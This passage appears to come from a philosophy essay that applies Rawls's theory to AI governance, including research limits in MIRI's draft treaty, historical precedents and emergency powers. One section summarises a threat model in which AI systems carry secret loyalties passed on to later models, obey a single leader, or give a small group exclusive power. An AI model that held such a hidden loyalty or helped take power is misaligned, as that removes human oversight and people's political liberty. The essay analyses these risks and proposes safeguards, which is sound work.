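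If attackers relied on AI, governments could monitor the AI systems instead of the people. An AI company can refuse to help design a pathogen and report a customer who keeps asking. This is far narrower than making everyone wear a camera, but it can still intrude on privacy, because many people tell chatbots things they would tell a doctor or write in a diary. A filter that blocks a few kinds of technical help leaves the central range of users' liberties intact, whereas sending the police every conversation about religion or revolution would not. Neither measure would catch someone who ran a freely available model on her own computer.

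The objection largely doesn't apply to the monitoring of equipment and materials. Screening orders for synthetic DNA reveals more than a register of AI chips, including which disease a laboratory is studying, but it doesn't affect anyone's worship, friendships or vote.

Screening DNA orders would also produce far fewer false alarms than watching everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all 800 plotters had to order DNA from suppliers with a million customers. The same 0.1 percent error rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, little more than one for each plotter, and a supplier could resolve most of them by asking the customer what the order was for. The number falls because screening covers a million people at the one point where plotters have to appear, instead of eight billion people all the time.

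Monitoring DNA suppliers works only as long as plotters have to use them. Cheap machines that make DNA at home would let plotters avoid the suppliers, which is why Bostrom wants to keep such machines out of general use. Restricting their sale would inconvenience hobbyists but, unlike a wearable surveillance tag, wouldn't restrict a basic liberty. If a weapon needed only common materials such as glass, metal and a battery, there would be no specialized supplier to monitor, and citizens would have to choose between universal surveillance and learning to survive the attacks.

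## Whether freedom of scientific inquiry protects AI research

MIRI's draft treaty forbids some research as well as capping computing, because the cap grows weaker as training methods improve. A government that adopted the treaty would have to tell scientists what they may not test, teach or publish. On Rawls's account, studying how machines learn might be a basic liberty, unlike owning a data center.

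### Science and Rawls's list

Rawls's list of basic liberties doesn't mention science, though freedom of thought covers part of it. Rawls says the priority of liberty protects the discussion of facts that bear on whether a society's institutions are just. A researcher who tests whether an AI system lies to its users is looking for such a fact, because citizens need it to decide how to regulate the company that sells the system. A government that stopped her from reporting the result would interfere with citizens' use of their sense of justice.

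The other moral power, the capacity to form and revise a view of the good, supports a broader argument, because people need knowledge to examine their aims. Charles Darwin's work led some readers to change their religious beliefs, and a convincing account of how a machine thinks might change what people believe about their own minds. The freedom to investigate may therefore deserve as much protection as liberty of conscience.

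This argument doesn't establish a right to do every kind of research. On the strict reading of Rawls, a liberty is basic only if people couldn't fully use their moral powers without it. People can use those powers, for example to reconsider their religion, without running a particle accelerator or training a large AI model, and hardly anyone has ever trained one. They mostly need to know what scientists have found and to have some assurance that nobody rigged the results.

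Rawls's warning against lengthening the list of basic liberties also applies. Suppose all research were a basic liberty, and a chemist wanted to test a nerve agent near a village. A court would have to weigh her basic liberty against the villagers' right to integrity of the person, when an ordinary safety law could have settled the matter. Rawls wanted a short list partly to avoid such open-ended balancing. If judges grew used to overriding basic liberties in easy cases, legal protection for preachers and newspapers would weaken too.

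Rawls also allows a theorist to draw up the list of basic liberties from the constitutions of successful democracies, but these differ in how they treat science. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 declares research free, and Hillgruber (2021), in *Wissenschaftsfreiheit*, describes this as a fundamental right that the Federal Constitutional Court has developed effectively. The clause gives legislators no general permission to limit research, so they can limit it only on the basis of something else the constitution protects, such as human life. This is fairly close to Rawls's rule for basic liberties. The US Constitution uses the word "science" only once, in the clause on copyright, as Weinstein points out in *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science* (2009). He adds that the Supreme Court had never squarely decided whether Americans have a right to do research.

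Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) commits governments to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research." Kinzelbach, in *The Freedom of Science and Academic Freedom*, explains that governments may limit this freedom, but generally only by law, for example to protect other people's rights or national security. National security is a looser ground than any Rawls accepts for limiting a basic liberty. Of the two countries that would run MIRI's treaty, only China has ratified the covenant and is bound by article 15. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it.

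### Reasons for scientific freedom

A society might have several reasons to leave scientists alone, and they don't all protect the same things. In *Scientific freedom*, Wilholt (2010) examines an argument about knowledge and another about politics. Wilholt (2012) also considers an argument from personal autonomy, which he traces to the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte. Fichte thought people had a human right to investigate anything, because nobody can be an independent person without free thought.

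Wilholt replies that autonomy gives a reason not to hinder someone who seeks knowledge by her own efforts, but most science today is a joint enterprise that the public pays for. Public roads also help people move freely, but nobody demands special freedom for road builders on that account. Frontier AI companies rely mainly on private money, so the comparison with roads doesn't fit them exactly. But the autonomy argument is about individuals, so it hardly covers a company with thousands of employees and several data centers.

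The argument about knowledge is that people make mistakes and cannot tell in advance which ideas will succeed, so a society learns more if many groups can try different approaches. Wilholt thinks this supports a free choice of method better than a free choice of topic. He adds that freedom defended this way is worth no more to a society than the knowledge it produces. An unorthodox idea might be the one that makes AI safe, so the argument supports letting safety researchers disagree, but it gives little support to letting them find cheaper ways of building a system that nobody can control.

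Wilholt argues on political grounds that citizens can't form sensible preferences about policy if powerful people steer science toward convenient results. He quotes the historian Friedrich Dahlmann, who said that science couldn't give up its power to be inconvenient to governments. Dahlmann's proposal brought freedom of science into German constitutional history in 1848. Wilholt extends the argument to other actors as powerful as governments, which could well include a large AI company that studies the dangers of its own products. This argument most protects research on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

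Wilholt concludes that an appeal to scientific freedom should start a public debate and never be used to settle it. Brown reaches a similar view in *Cosa significa avere un diritto alla ricerca?*, which compares a right to research understood as an individual's protection against interference with one understood as a claim to membership in a society of citizens. Brown prefers the second, which supports a general right to inquire but doesn't protect every scientific project. On his view, voters could forbid a particular training run without denying anyone's right to ask questions about AI.

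The philosopher Philip Kitcher would go further and limit some inquiry because of the conclusions it tends to reach. According to Eigi's *Two Millian Arguments*, Kitcher thinks political and epistemic biases in certain fields push research toward conclusions that threaten the freedom of underprivileged groups. His argument resembles Rawls's exception, since it would limit one freedom to protect another. But officials who can decide which conclusions are too harmful to look for can also use that power to protect their own mistakes. A limit on a dangerous procedure is easier to apply honestly because it applies regardless of the results.

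### From a thought to a training run

*What Are Basic Liberties?* repeats an example from the philosopher James Nickel. Freedom of movement is a basic liberty, but traveling to a political rally matters far more than going on vacation. A government might therefore restrict vacation travel but never travel to a rally. Research can be divided similarly, although Rawls doesn't do this.

| Part of research | Example from AI | Likely protection on Rawls's account |
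|---|---|---|
| Thinking and discussing | Working out a training method on paper and arguing about it | Very strong, as freedom of thought |
| Publishing | Posting a new algorithm | Strong for findings that bear on public decisions, weaker for instructions |
| Experimenting | Trying the algorithm on a few chips | The general presumption against needless limits |
| Using large shared or dangerous resources | Training a frontier model | The same presumption, which serious danger to others easily outweighs |

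Of the kinds of AI research, training a frontier model has the weakest claim to protection as free inquiry. Rawls argues that even political speakers must give up any special claim to the free use of social resources, because free speech would become unworkable if everyone had such a claim. He also holds that each person can have a greater liberty only if everyone else has it too. A scientist who claims the freedom to train a possibly uncontrollable system must therefore grant it to every rival, including careless ones. According to a statement from Freie Universität Berlin, the search for truth does not justify every means, which places a similar limit on science in general.

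Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is harder to place because it resembles speech but also gives anyone who downloads them a model they can run. It is more like mailing out live bacteria than describing them. Scher and colleagues call the inner workings of these models effectively opaque to human observers, so a reader learns little from the weights themselves. Publishing a dangerous model's weights therefore belongs near the bottom of the scale. Still, outside researchers who have the weights can find faults that a company missed or hid, and Wilholt's political argument supports giving them access. A government could require supervised access for independent researchers without letting everyone download the model.

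Publishing an algorithm belongs in the same category as other publishing, but it is the most difficult case because the same few pages can teach readers how learning works and save a reckless developer a year of effort.

These activities are becoming harder to separate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers software that would check users' prompts and AI models' answers for signs of forbidden research. A mathematician who once used a notebook may now develop her ideas in conversation with an AI system. Checking that conversation would mean inspecting her thinking before she had published or tested anything.

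### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists to postpone certain experiments. Scientists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and Berg had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether such bacteria could spread disease.

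Biologists generally kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide how it should end. They recommended stricter containment for riskier experiments, including weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. Scher and colleagues recount that the resulting guidelines still prohibited some especially dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US government issued its own rules in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

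The pause applied to experiments and left everyone free to think, argue and publish. It also began with a published letter, so critics could say that Berg was wrong. The pause is therefore a good precedent for pausing dangerous AI experiments but a poor one for keeping algorithms secret.

Asilomar has limits even as a model for overseeing experiments. Few biologists had money at stake in 1974, while AI companies compete for enormous profits. Biologists could also learn about the danger from small, contained tests, whereas some dangers of AI may appear only in very capable systems. And the scientists at Asilomar were deciding a question that affected everyone. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some of the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at local universities while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards,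 which suggests that ordinary citizens can make sensible decisions about difficult science.

### The hydrogen bomb article, 1979

*The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government argued that his sources didn't matter, because American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped publication. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would leave nobody to exercise the right to publish.

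That September a newspaper printed similar information, so the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court therefore never had the chance to decide whether the doctrine, known as "born secret," violates freedom of speech.

The judge's argument is essentially the argument from extinction on route two. Rawls says that free political speech rules out prior restraint (stopping the press before it publishes) "except for special cases," and a usable bomb design could be one. But Morland wanted to show that excessive secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear weapons properly. The judge thought they could have that debate without the technical details. He was probably right about most of the details, but readers needed some of them to judge whether the government was keeping real secrets.

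No catastrophe followed the publication of the hydrogen bomb article, but that isn't very reassuring about AI. A country that wants a hydrogen bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, a working fission bomb and a large weapons program, so an article helps it only a little. A better training algorithm could reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and so remove one of the main obstacles to building dangerous AI.

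### Source code as speech in *Bernstein*

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules, and officials told him he needed a license. The government feared that encryption would help terrorists and other targets of investigation hide their messages. Bernstein sued in 1995.

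In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license. The ruling is a weaker precedent than people often suppose. As Weinstein explains, the court withdrew it later that year so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then exempted publicly available source code, and Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. In Peter Junger's similar case, another appeals court did not decide how strictly judges should examine such rules.

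The withdrawn opinion covered only source code that people can read, so its reasoning would help someone who publishes a training algorithm much more than someone who publishes weights. The history also gives reason not to trust officials' fears too readily. Strong encryption now protects banking and private messages, and a strict licensing rule could have left ordinary people less secure.

### Research limits in MIRI's draft

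Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea," but consider it necessary here. Their draft would restrict research on major improvements in training general-purpose AI, ways to train AI outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, if the work doesn't advance general capabilities. Officials would classify restricted research as either controlled, which scientists could do under monitoring, or prohibited. Governments could not legally do prohibited research either.

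The case for these limits is serious. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep sixteen such chips without declaring them, so its hardware cap wouldn't stop this work. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about seven.

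Enforcement could become intrusive because an experiment on eight chips is easy to hide among thousands of legal ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore considers sting operations, lie detectors, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and official review of papers before publication. It lists prison as a possible penalty and offers a guess that criminalization would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. It also warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

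A researcher often can't know beforehand whether a result will be restricted. Someone who discovers why models deceive their users may also learn how to make them more capable. The draft sensibly provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries, but a cautious scientist might still avoid the whole subject. Scher and colleagues would also allow later limits on other routes to AI, including connectomics (the mapping of the brain's wiring), and a limit that reached neuroscience laboratories would be hard to call narrow.

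### Whether a ban on publishing algorithms restricts content

Regulations of speech, in Rawls's sense, govern when, where and how people speak. A ban on algorithmic advances would instead restrict content, because an official enforcing it would have to read a paper and forbid it for the ideas in it.

Defenders of restrictions can answer that people use such a paper as a tool. Weinstein distinguishes speech that persuades people from speech that helps them do something. He suggests asking whether a limit on science affects individual rights or mainly concerns general welfare, which elected officials should decide. Justice Brandeis's remedy of more speech also works badly here. It relies on critics to refute false claims, and they cannot refute a recipe that is dangerous because it is correct.

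Weinstein notes that the legal scholar Eugene Volokh disagrees and would give the search for scientific truth as much protection as political speech. Weinstein's example shows why scientific and political speech are difficult to separate. In 2005 two researchers modeled an attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, and the government asked a journal not to publish their article because terrorists might use it. The article also criticized the dairy industry's weak security, which is a political matter. The journal delayed the article, then published it after finding that the key information was already easily available online.

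The most workable answer is to treat a finding differently from the instructions for reproducing it. Voters need to know that someone has cut the cost of training a dangerous model by 90%, since this affects whether a cap still works, but they rarely need the code. A ban on publishing the code would be easier to defend than a ban on reporting the discovery. It would still limit freedom of thought, so under Rawls's rule a government could impose it only to protect basic liberties, not to keep its own companies ahead of foreign competitors. If a ban also silenced political argument, it would have to meet Rawls's much stricter crisis test.

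A ban on publication alone would also further concentrate control of AI. A company could keep using its secret methods while universities and smaller rivals had no legal way to learn them. MIRI's draft avoids this by forbidding the research as well.

### The withheld cryptography results

A recent case shows how scientists can report a finding without publishing the instructions. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates. But they told the public that the weaknesses existed and advised people to move to newer standards, which the weaknesses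 don't affect.

The companies' decision not to publish did not by itself restrict anyone's basic liberty. Freedom to publish includes freedom not to, and the companies don't mention a government order. But a government can still put pressure on a company that it regulates and consults with closely, so "voluntary" may not fully describe the decision. Scientists elsewhere also can't check the claims, and for now a few people have knowledge that might help them attack other people's systems.

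Both sides of the argument about AI research can use this case. Supporters of secrecy can say that responsible researchers already accept it when publication would endanger others. Opponents can cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies mention with approval. She argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument counts more against banning research than against temporarily withholding a method, since the companies did the research and used it to warn people.

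Secrecy about cryptography can also end sooner. Once everyone has moved to the new standards, the old weaknesses will matter much less, though messages already intercepted may remain at risk. No similar replacement would make a powerful training algorithm harmless. It would stay dangerous until researchers learned to control the systems it produced, which might take decades.

### Debating a ban without the banned research

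A government could forbid a method and still let citizens criticize the ban, but they might not know enough to argue well. If officials said that a paper would let anyone train a dangerous model at home, most people would have to take their word for it, and the author, who might be best able to contradict them, would have been silenced.

A court could at least hear the author in private. Each secrecy order could expire unless the court renewed it, and the government could publish how many orders it had issued and in which fields. According to Scher and colleagues, the United States has placed hundreds of patent secrecy orders on inventions related to cryptography over the decades. Citizens can debate whether that number is too high without reading any of the patents, though not whether a particular order was justified.

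Debating MIRI's treaty would also require some open research. The case for its research limits relies partly on a published estimate of how fast algorithms improve. If scientists couldn't publish later estimates, voters couldn't tell whether the limits were working, had become too weak or were no longer necessary. The draft doesn't clearly forbid such estimates, but it bans sharing prohibited research, and a nervous official might decide that an estimate revealed too much about the methods behind it. An explicit right to publish these estimates would remove that doubt.

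## Temporary powers and the duty to restore equal liberty

A secrecy order that lapses unless a court renews it takes away a liberty for a limited time. Someone who defends concentrated control of AI can promise that much larger restrictions will also be temporary. Even if she showed that conditions are unfavorable, or that restricting the basic liberties serves liberty, Rawls's theory would still require the people in charge to restore equal liberty and would limit what they could do until then.

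### What Rawls requires on the way to equal liberty

Rawls accepts unequal liberty below the threshold only as a step toward equal liberty for everyone, a condition he repeats in section 82 of *A Theory of Justice*. In section 39 he adds that a society that can't establish all the basic liberties at once should start with the more central ones, and that it must make sure its changes will one day remove the need for the restrictions.

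Suppose a poor country has no voter rolls and no trained election officials. Its government might be justified in postponing national elections for four years if it spent that time registering voters and training officials, and if it did not restrict churches or newspapers. If it spent the time building a palace, it would lose that justification, even though the country would be just as poor.

The duty to restore equal liberty would require anyone who controls AI to work to end the need for their own power, not just hold the danger in check year after year. They could, for instance, pay for safety research and train inspectors who could later serve a democracy.

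Rawls also distinguishes limits that come from nature or history from limits that respond to injustice. When nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, citizens have to find a fair way to live with that ignorance. But if a company knows its system is dangerous and hides the test results, the just response is to stop the company. A government that silenced everyone because one company had lied would be treating an injustice as a natural limit.

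Citizens' gratitude afterwards would be poor evidence that a controller had acted justly, because a controller with the world's most persuasive AI could probably produce a good deal of approval. In his discussion of paternalism, Rawls imagines a psychological process that could convert a person to a different religion against her wishes, after which she would sincerely accept her new beliefs. He says that nobody may use it on her, even though she would later approve.

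### Captives enslaved instead of killed

Rawls sets narrow limits on his example of the city-states that enslave prisoners of war instead of killing them. He requires that every citizen risk capture and that the slavery not be hereditary, and he assumes that the cities are roughly equal and that the captors don't treat their slaves too severely. Nobody may defend the agreement by citing the profits from the slaves' work or the art and learning it supports. Rawls expects the cities to abandon the agreement in time and exchange prisoners instead.

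Like this agreement, concentrated control of AI offers people a loss of liberty in place of death, but it would break most of Rawls's limits. The directors of a company that took control would know they would be giving the orders, whereas a citizen of one of the cities doesn't know whether she will be captor or captive. Permanent control would also be hereditary, because children born under it would lack political liberty too. A controller that turned down a workable system of shared inspection would be like a city that kept its slaves after its enemies offered to exchange prisoners.

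### Simmons's tests for a transition

A. John Simmons examined this part of Rawls's theory in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (Hendrix 2010) explains that Simmons would require any policy for moving an unjust society toward justice to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. The wording is Rawls's own, and *Burdened Societies and Transitional Justice* quotes it from his later book *The Law of Peoples*. Simmons adds that a society should reduce its worst injustices before its lesser ones.

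Simmons judges a policy as part of a strategy for ending all of a society's injustices, not just by its immediate results. A society may therefore sometimes choose a policy that is worse in the short term because a more attractive one would permanently prevent full justice. Since extinction would also permanently prevent it, a defender of concentrated control could present a few years without equal votes as the worse short-term policy that keeps full justice possible.

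But by the same standard, she has to show that control would lead back to equal liberty. In Rawls's nonideal theory, the aim of a transition is a just society, so survival alone doesn't count as success. If control gave humanity a 97 percent chance of surviving, and the controller then had a 60 percent chance of giving up its power, the strategy would have about a 58 percent chance of succeeding.

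Hendrix doubts that anyone can predict where a long series of reforms will lead. He notes that neither Rawls nor Simmons defines moral permissibility very precisely, and that theorists have reasons to distrust their own political judgment. He suggests that people may do best to start with injustices they already know how to reduce. This advice is sensible when people can correct their mistakes, but harder to follow when a mistake might cause extinction. Hendrix's doubts still count against trusting a controller's plan for restoring equal liberty.

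### McLaughlin on extinction and protest

Existential risk may also affect what citizens can justly do against those in power. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, asks why philosophers of climate justice rarely mention human extinction when climate activists mention it all the time. The philosophers usually begin with a limit on acceptable warming, such as a level that wouldn't prolong global poverty, and then ask who should pay to stay below it. Any such limit rules out extinction, so the subject arises only when countries fail to do their share, which makes it a matter for nonideal theory.

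McLaughlin thinks the most promising approach is to connect extinction with protest. A possible catastrophe might justify actions that would otherwise be wrong, such as letting the air out of SUV tires, a tactic the writer Andreas Malm defends. McLaughlin doesn't decide how far protesters may go and warns that appeals to extinction can look like "a blank cheque."

The article concerns climate change and doesn't discuss AI. Still, if the warning applies to people who deflate tires, it applies far more strongly to a government that wants sole control of the most powerful technology in the world. McLaughlin's argument could also give citizens a reason for exceptional resistance if such a government refused to step down. This would require Porter and Gibbons's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent despotism, rather than McLaughlin's, which covers only extinction.

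### Rules for ending an emergency

When an invasion or a revolt threatened the Roman Republic, a consul named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator could command the army and overrule other officials for up to six months. The consul normally named somebody else, so the man who declared the emergency didn't get the power. According to Roman tradition, the dictator Cincinnatus defeated the enemy and resigned after about two weeks.

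The six-month limit on dictatorships worked only while armies wouldn't help a dictator break it. The system lasted some three centuries, partly because the soldiers were citizens who went home after the campaign. Sulla's soldiers, however, looked to him for their rewards, and in 82 BC he used them to take Rome and became dictator with no time limit. He later resigned, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

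In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to make emergencies harder to prolong. A president could act alone for about a week after a major attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months, but each later extension would need more votes: 60 percent, then 70, then 80. After six months, 21 members of a 100-member legislature could end the emergency by refusing to extend it. South Africa's constitution has a simpler rule, which requires 60 percent for every extension after the first.

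An expiry date does little to limit an emergency power if the person who holds the power can renew it. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979, after Iranians took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than forty years later.

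International law also limits emergency powers. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) lets a state suspend some rights when an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must tell other countries which rights it has suspended and why, and when the suspension ends. It may never suspend certain rights, including freedom from torture and slavery, protection from retroactive criminal laws, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The right to vote isn't one of them, so the covenant doesn't absolutely protect the liberty that people would lose first under concentrated control. The United States has ratified the covenant, but China has only signed it.

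In 1984 a group of international lawyers met in Siracusa, Sicily, to work out what these limits mean in practice. Under their non-binding Siracusa Principles, each measure must respond to an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and a state may not act "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger." Legislatures must review the emergency regularly, and ordinary courts must stay open. Afterwards the state must restore every right in full, correct injustices and compensate the people who suffered them.

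The Siracusa test of danger may be too strict for AI, as Rawls's standard of evidence is. But that is no reason for a defender of concentrated control to reject the duties that apply after an emergency, since restoring people's rights once the danger has passed doesn't make anyone less safe.

### Whether emergency powers end

*This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reports that nine in ten constitutions provide for states of emergency and that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014. COVID-19 led 99 governments, about half the world's total, to declare one by May 10, 2020. Because the virus reached almost every country at about the same time, researchers could compare how governments responded to the same threat.

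Bjørnskov and Voigt scored constitutions on how easily a government could declare an emergency and how much power it would gain, which could include the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. If governments had cared only about saving lives, those with worse outbreaks should have been more likely to declare an emergency. *This time is different?* concludes that the power a government stood to gain was the main influence on its decision, and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. But many governments acted before the worst had arrived, so the early figures may not capture the danger they were trying to avoid.

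The evidence on whether emergency powers make people safer is also discouraging. In earlier work on natural disasters, Bjørnskov and Voigt found more deaths in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency powers, after adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected. They also found that countries under a state of emergency after a terrorist attack were more likely to suffer further attacks. Neither finding proves that the powers did harm. The disaster pattern appeared whether or not a government had declared an emergency, so some other feature of these countries may explain it. The link with further attacks may arise because governments prolong emergencies when they expect more attacks. But the findings make it hard to assume that more power brings more safety.

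Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a country's chance of decline in a normal year were 4 percent, it would be 7 percent during an emergency. The estimate isn't very stable, since the first edition of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put it at 59 percent. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and can also make the patient worse. A president who already wants to weaken the courts is more likely to declare an emergency, so the emergency may cause only part of the decline.

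While the pandemic was still going on, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, found that governments had already lifted half of their COVID-19 states of emergency. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, reports that the pandemic made some existing democratic decline worse but probably didn't undermine democracy as such, partly because of constitutional checks and popular backlash. The review leaves the long-term effects open.

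Hungary shows how a government can replace one emergency with another. According to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, the Hungarian parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely from March 30, 2020. In May 2022, as the pandemic emergency was about to end, his government declared a new one because of the war in neighboring Ukraine.

Governments may also keep what they built during an emergency after the legal powers end. Think Global Health notes that many of the surveillance programs governments began after September 11 still existed in some form 20 years later. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers several ways terrorism might damage democracy and tentatively concludes that the growth of the state's machinery and the corrosion of politics are the most likely, ahead of emergency powers.

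A government can also avoid the rules for declared emergencies by not declaring one. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees during the pandemic without a state of emergency, and that India imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. According to ICNL's *What Happens to Civic Space After COVID?*, 175 countries took emergency measures. International IDEA's *Taking Stock After Two Years of Covid-19* (2022) found that 59 percent of 166 countries invoked some form of legal exception, but that most of the countries with the steepest declines had not declared a state of emergency. Limits on emergency control of AI would therefore have to apply to the powers themselves, whatever a government called them.

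### How AI could help a small group take or keep power

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some members climbed fences to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members present voted unanimously to end it, and before dawn Yoon complied, as the constitution required. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it noted that citizens had resisted and that soldiers and police had carried out their duties only passively.

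The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparison of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey reports a clear link between states of emergency and the faster erosion of democracy. In South Korea in 2024, the legislature was able to stop the process, but it needed soldiers who hesitated. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for such people's cooperation. They describe three dangers:

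- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. These systems wouldn't hesitate outside a parliament building.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty to him. If those systems helped to train later ones, they could pass the loyalty on, and an army might eventually install them without knowing whom they served.
- A small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. It would then have the equivalent of a vast staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else could match.

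The argument is about what more capable AI could do, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent groups.

Concentrated control would make all three precautions harder to take. The arrangement includes exclusive access, a single leadership would decide whom the systems obeyed, and secrecy would exclude many of the people who might discover a hidden loyalty. The leaders could keep power without a coup by refusing to leave when their term expired, and citizens who had lost their bargaining power would have little means of removing them.

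Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for an arrangement that becomes practically impossible to change. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, point out that institutions tend to last because earlier decisions constrain later ones, and that former colonies still struggle with institutions their colonizers installed. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who worries that AI surveillance and longer lifespans could let a dictator rule for a very long time. Past dictatorships have often weakened when the ruler died and his followers fought over the succession. That opportunity for change would disappear if the ruler lived for centuries, or if AI systems kept enforcing his instructions after his death.

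### A danger with no visible end

Even an honest controller would have trouble knowing when to lift the restrictions. An epidemic ends when infections fall, and a war may end with a treaty, but a long period without an AI disaster could mean either that the danger had passed or that only the controls were preventing one.

People also wouldn't forget how to build dangerous systems, and more people would be able to build them as chips and training methods improved. If control is justified by the risk that someone might build a system nobody can stop, that justification could grow stronger every year. The controller's own work might strengthen it further, because each new system it built could also be too dangerous to share.

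Meanwhile, the chance of ending the arrangement could shrink. Suppose legislators have a 50 percent chance of ending it each year. The chance that it lasts more than ten years is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. But if their chance starts at 50 percent and halves every year, as AI takes over more of the work that soldiers and officials do, the chance that the arrangement never ends is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 29 percent. If legislators hadn't ended it within three years, they would have only about a 12 percent chance of ever doing so. These invented figures illustrate why a first deadline six months away is much safer than one five years away.

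The defender can reply that a deadline is dangerous too. Under Ackerman's rule, 21 legislators out of 100 could end a ban on training systems that the other 79 thought might kill everyone. This is a good reason not to apply the rule to safety limits. A cap on training doesn't restrict a basic liberty, so a legislature can pass it as an ordinary law and keep it for as long as a majority wants. Only powers that restrict basic liberties, such as censorship, detention without trial and the suspension of elections, need to lapse.

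### A checklist for emergency control of AI

Any law that gives someone emergency control of AI should meet five requirements:

- **Stated trigger:** the law names a danger that outsiders can verify, such as a system that repeatedly escapes its operators in independent tests. It also says what evidence would end the emergency. Limits on political speech or voting have to pass Rawls's crisis test as well.
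- **Expiry:** the powers lapse after a few months at most, and the government then restores everyone's rights in full. It can't switch to a different danger to keep them, as Hungary's government did.
- **Outside judge of renewal:** people who don't hold the powers decide whether to extend them, and each extension needs more votes than the last. They see secret evidence for themselves and can question independent experts about it.
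- **Protected liberties:** freedom of conscience, bodily integrity, fair trials and the freedom to criticize the controller remain in force. Elections go ahead on schedule unless officials truly can't hold them.
- **Retained means of resistance:** courts, legislators and armed forces keep the practical ability to remove a controller that won't leave. They don't depend on AI systems that the controller can command or switch off.

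MIRI's draft treaty is a useful test because it is so detailed, though Scher and colleagues designed it as a lasting agreement rather than a set of emergency powers. The checklist requires a trigger and an expiry date for the treaty's limits on research and publishing and for its searches of people leaving suspected sites, because these can restrict basic liberties. It doesn't require them for the treaty's caps on computing.

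The draft does only moderately well on the trigger. Its limits begin when the treaty takes effect, whether or not anyone has shown that a particular kind of research is dangerous. Outsiders could partly check the safety record that Scher and colleagues would require before lifting the limits, but the draft would need to specify which problems count and who decides that researchers have solved them.

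The treaty fails the requirements on expiry and renewal, because it has no end date and the two governments with the most power under it also control its amendments. Member countries' legislatures could instead vote every six months on whether to keep the research limits, with a larger majority required each time. China's legislature wouldn't be an independent judge, so the rule would need to let other members' legislatures end the limits without its agreement.

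The draft should also list the protected liberties, including the right to criticize the treaty and a refugee scientist's right to refuse an interview with officials from the country she fled, neither of which would weaken the cap.

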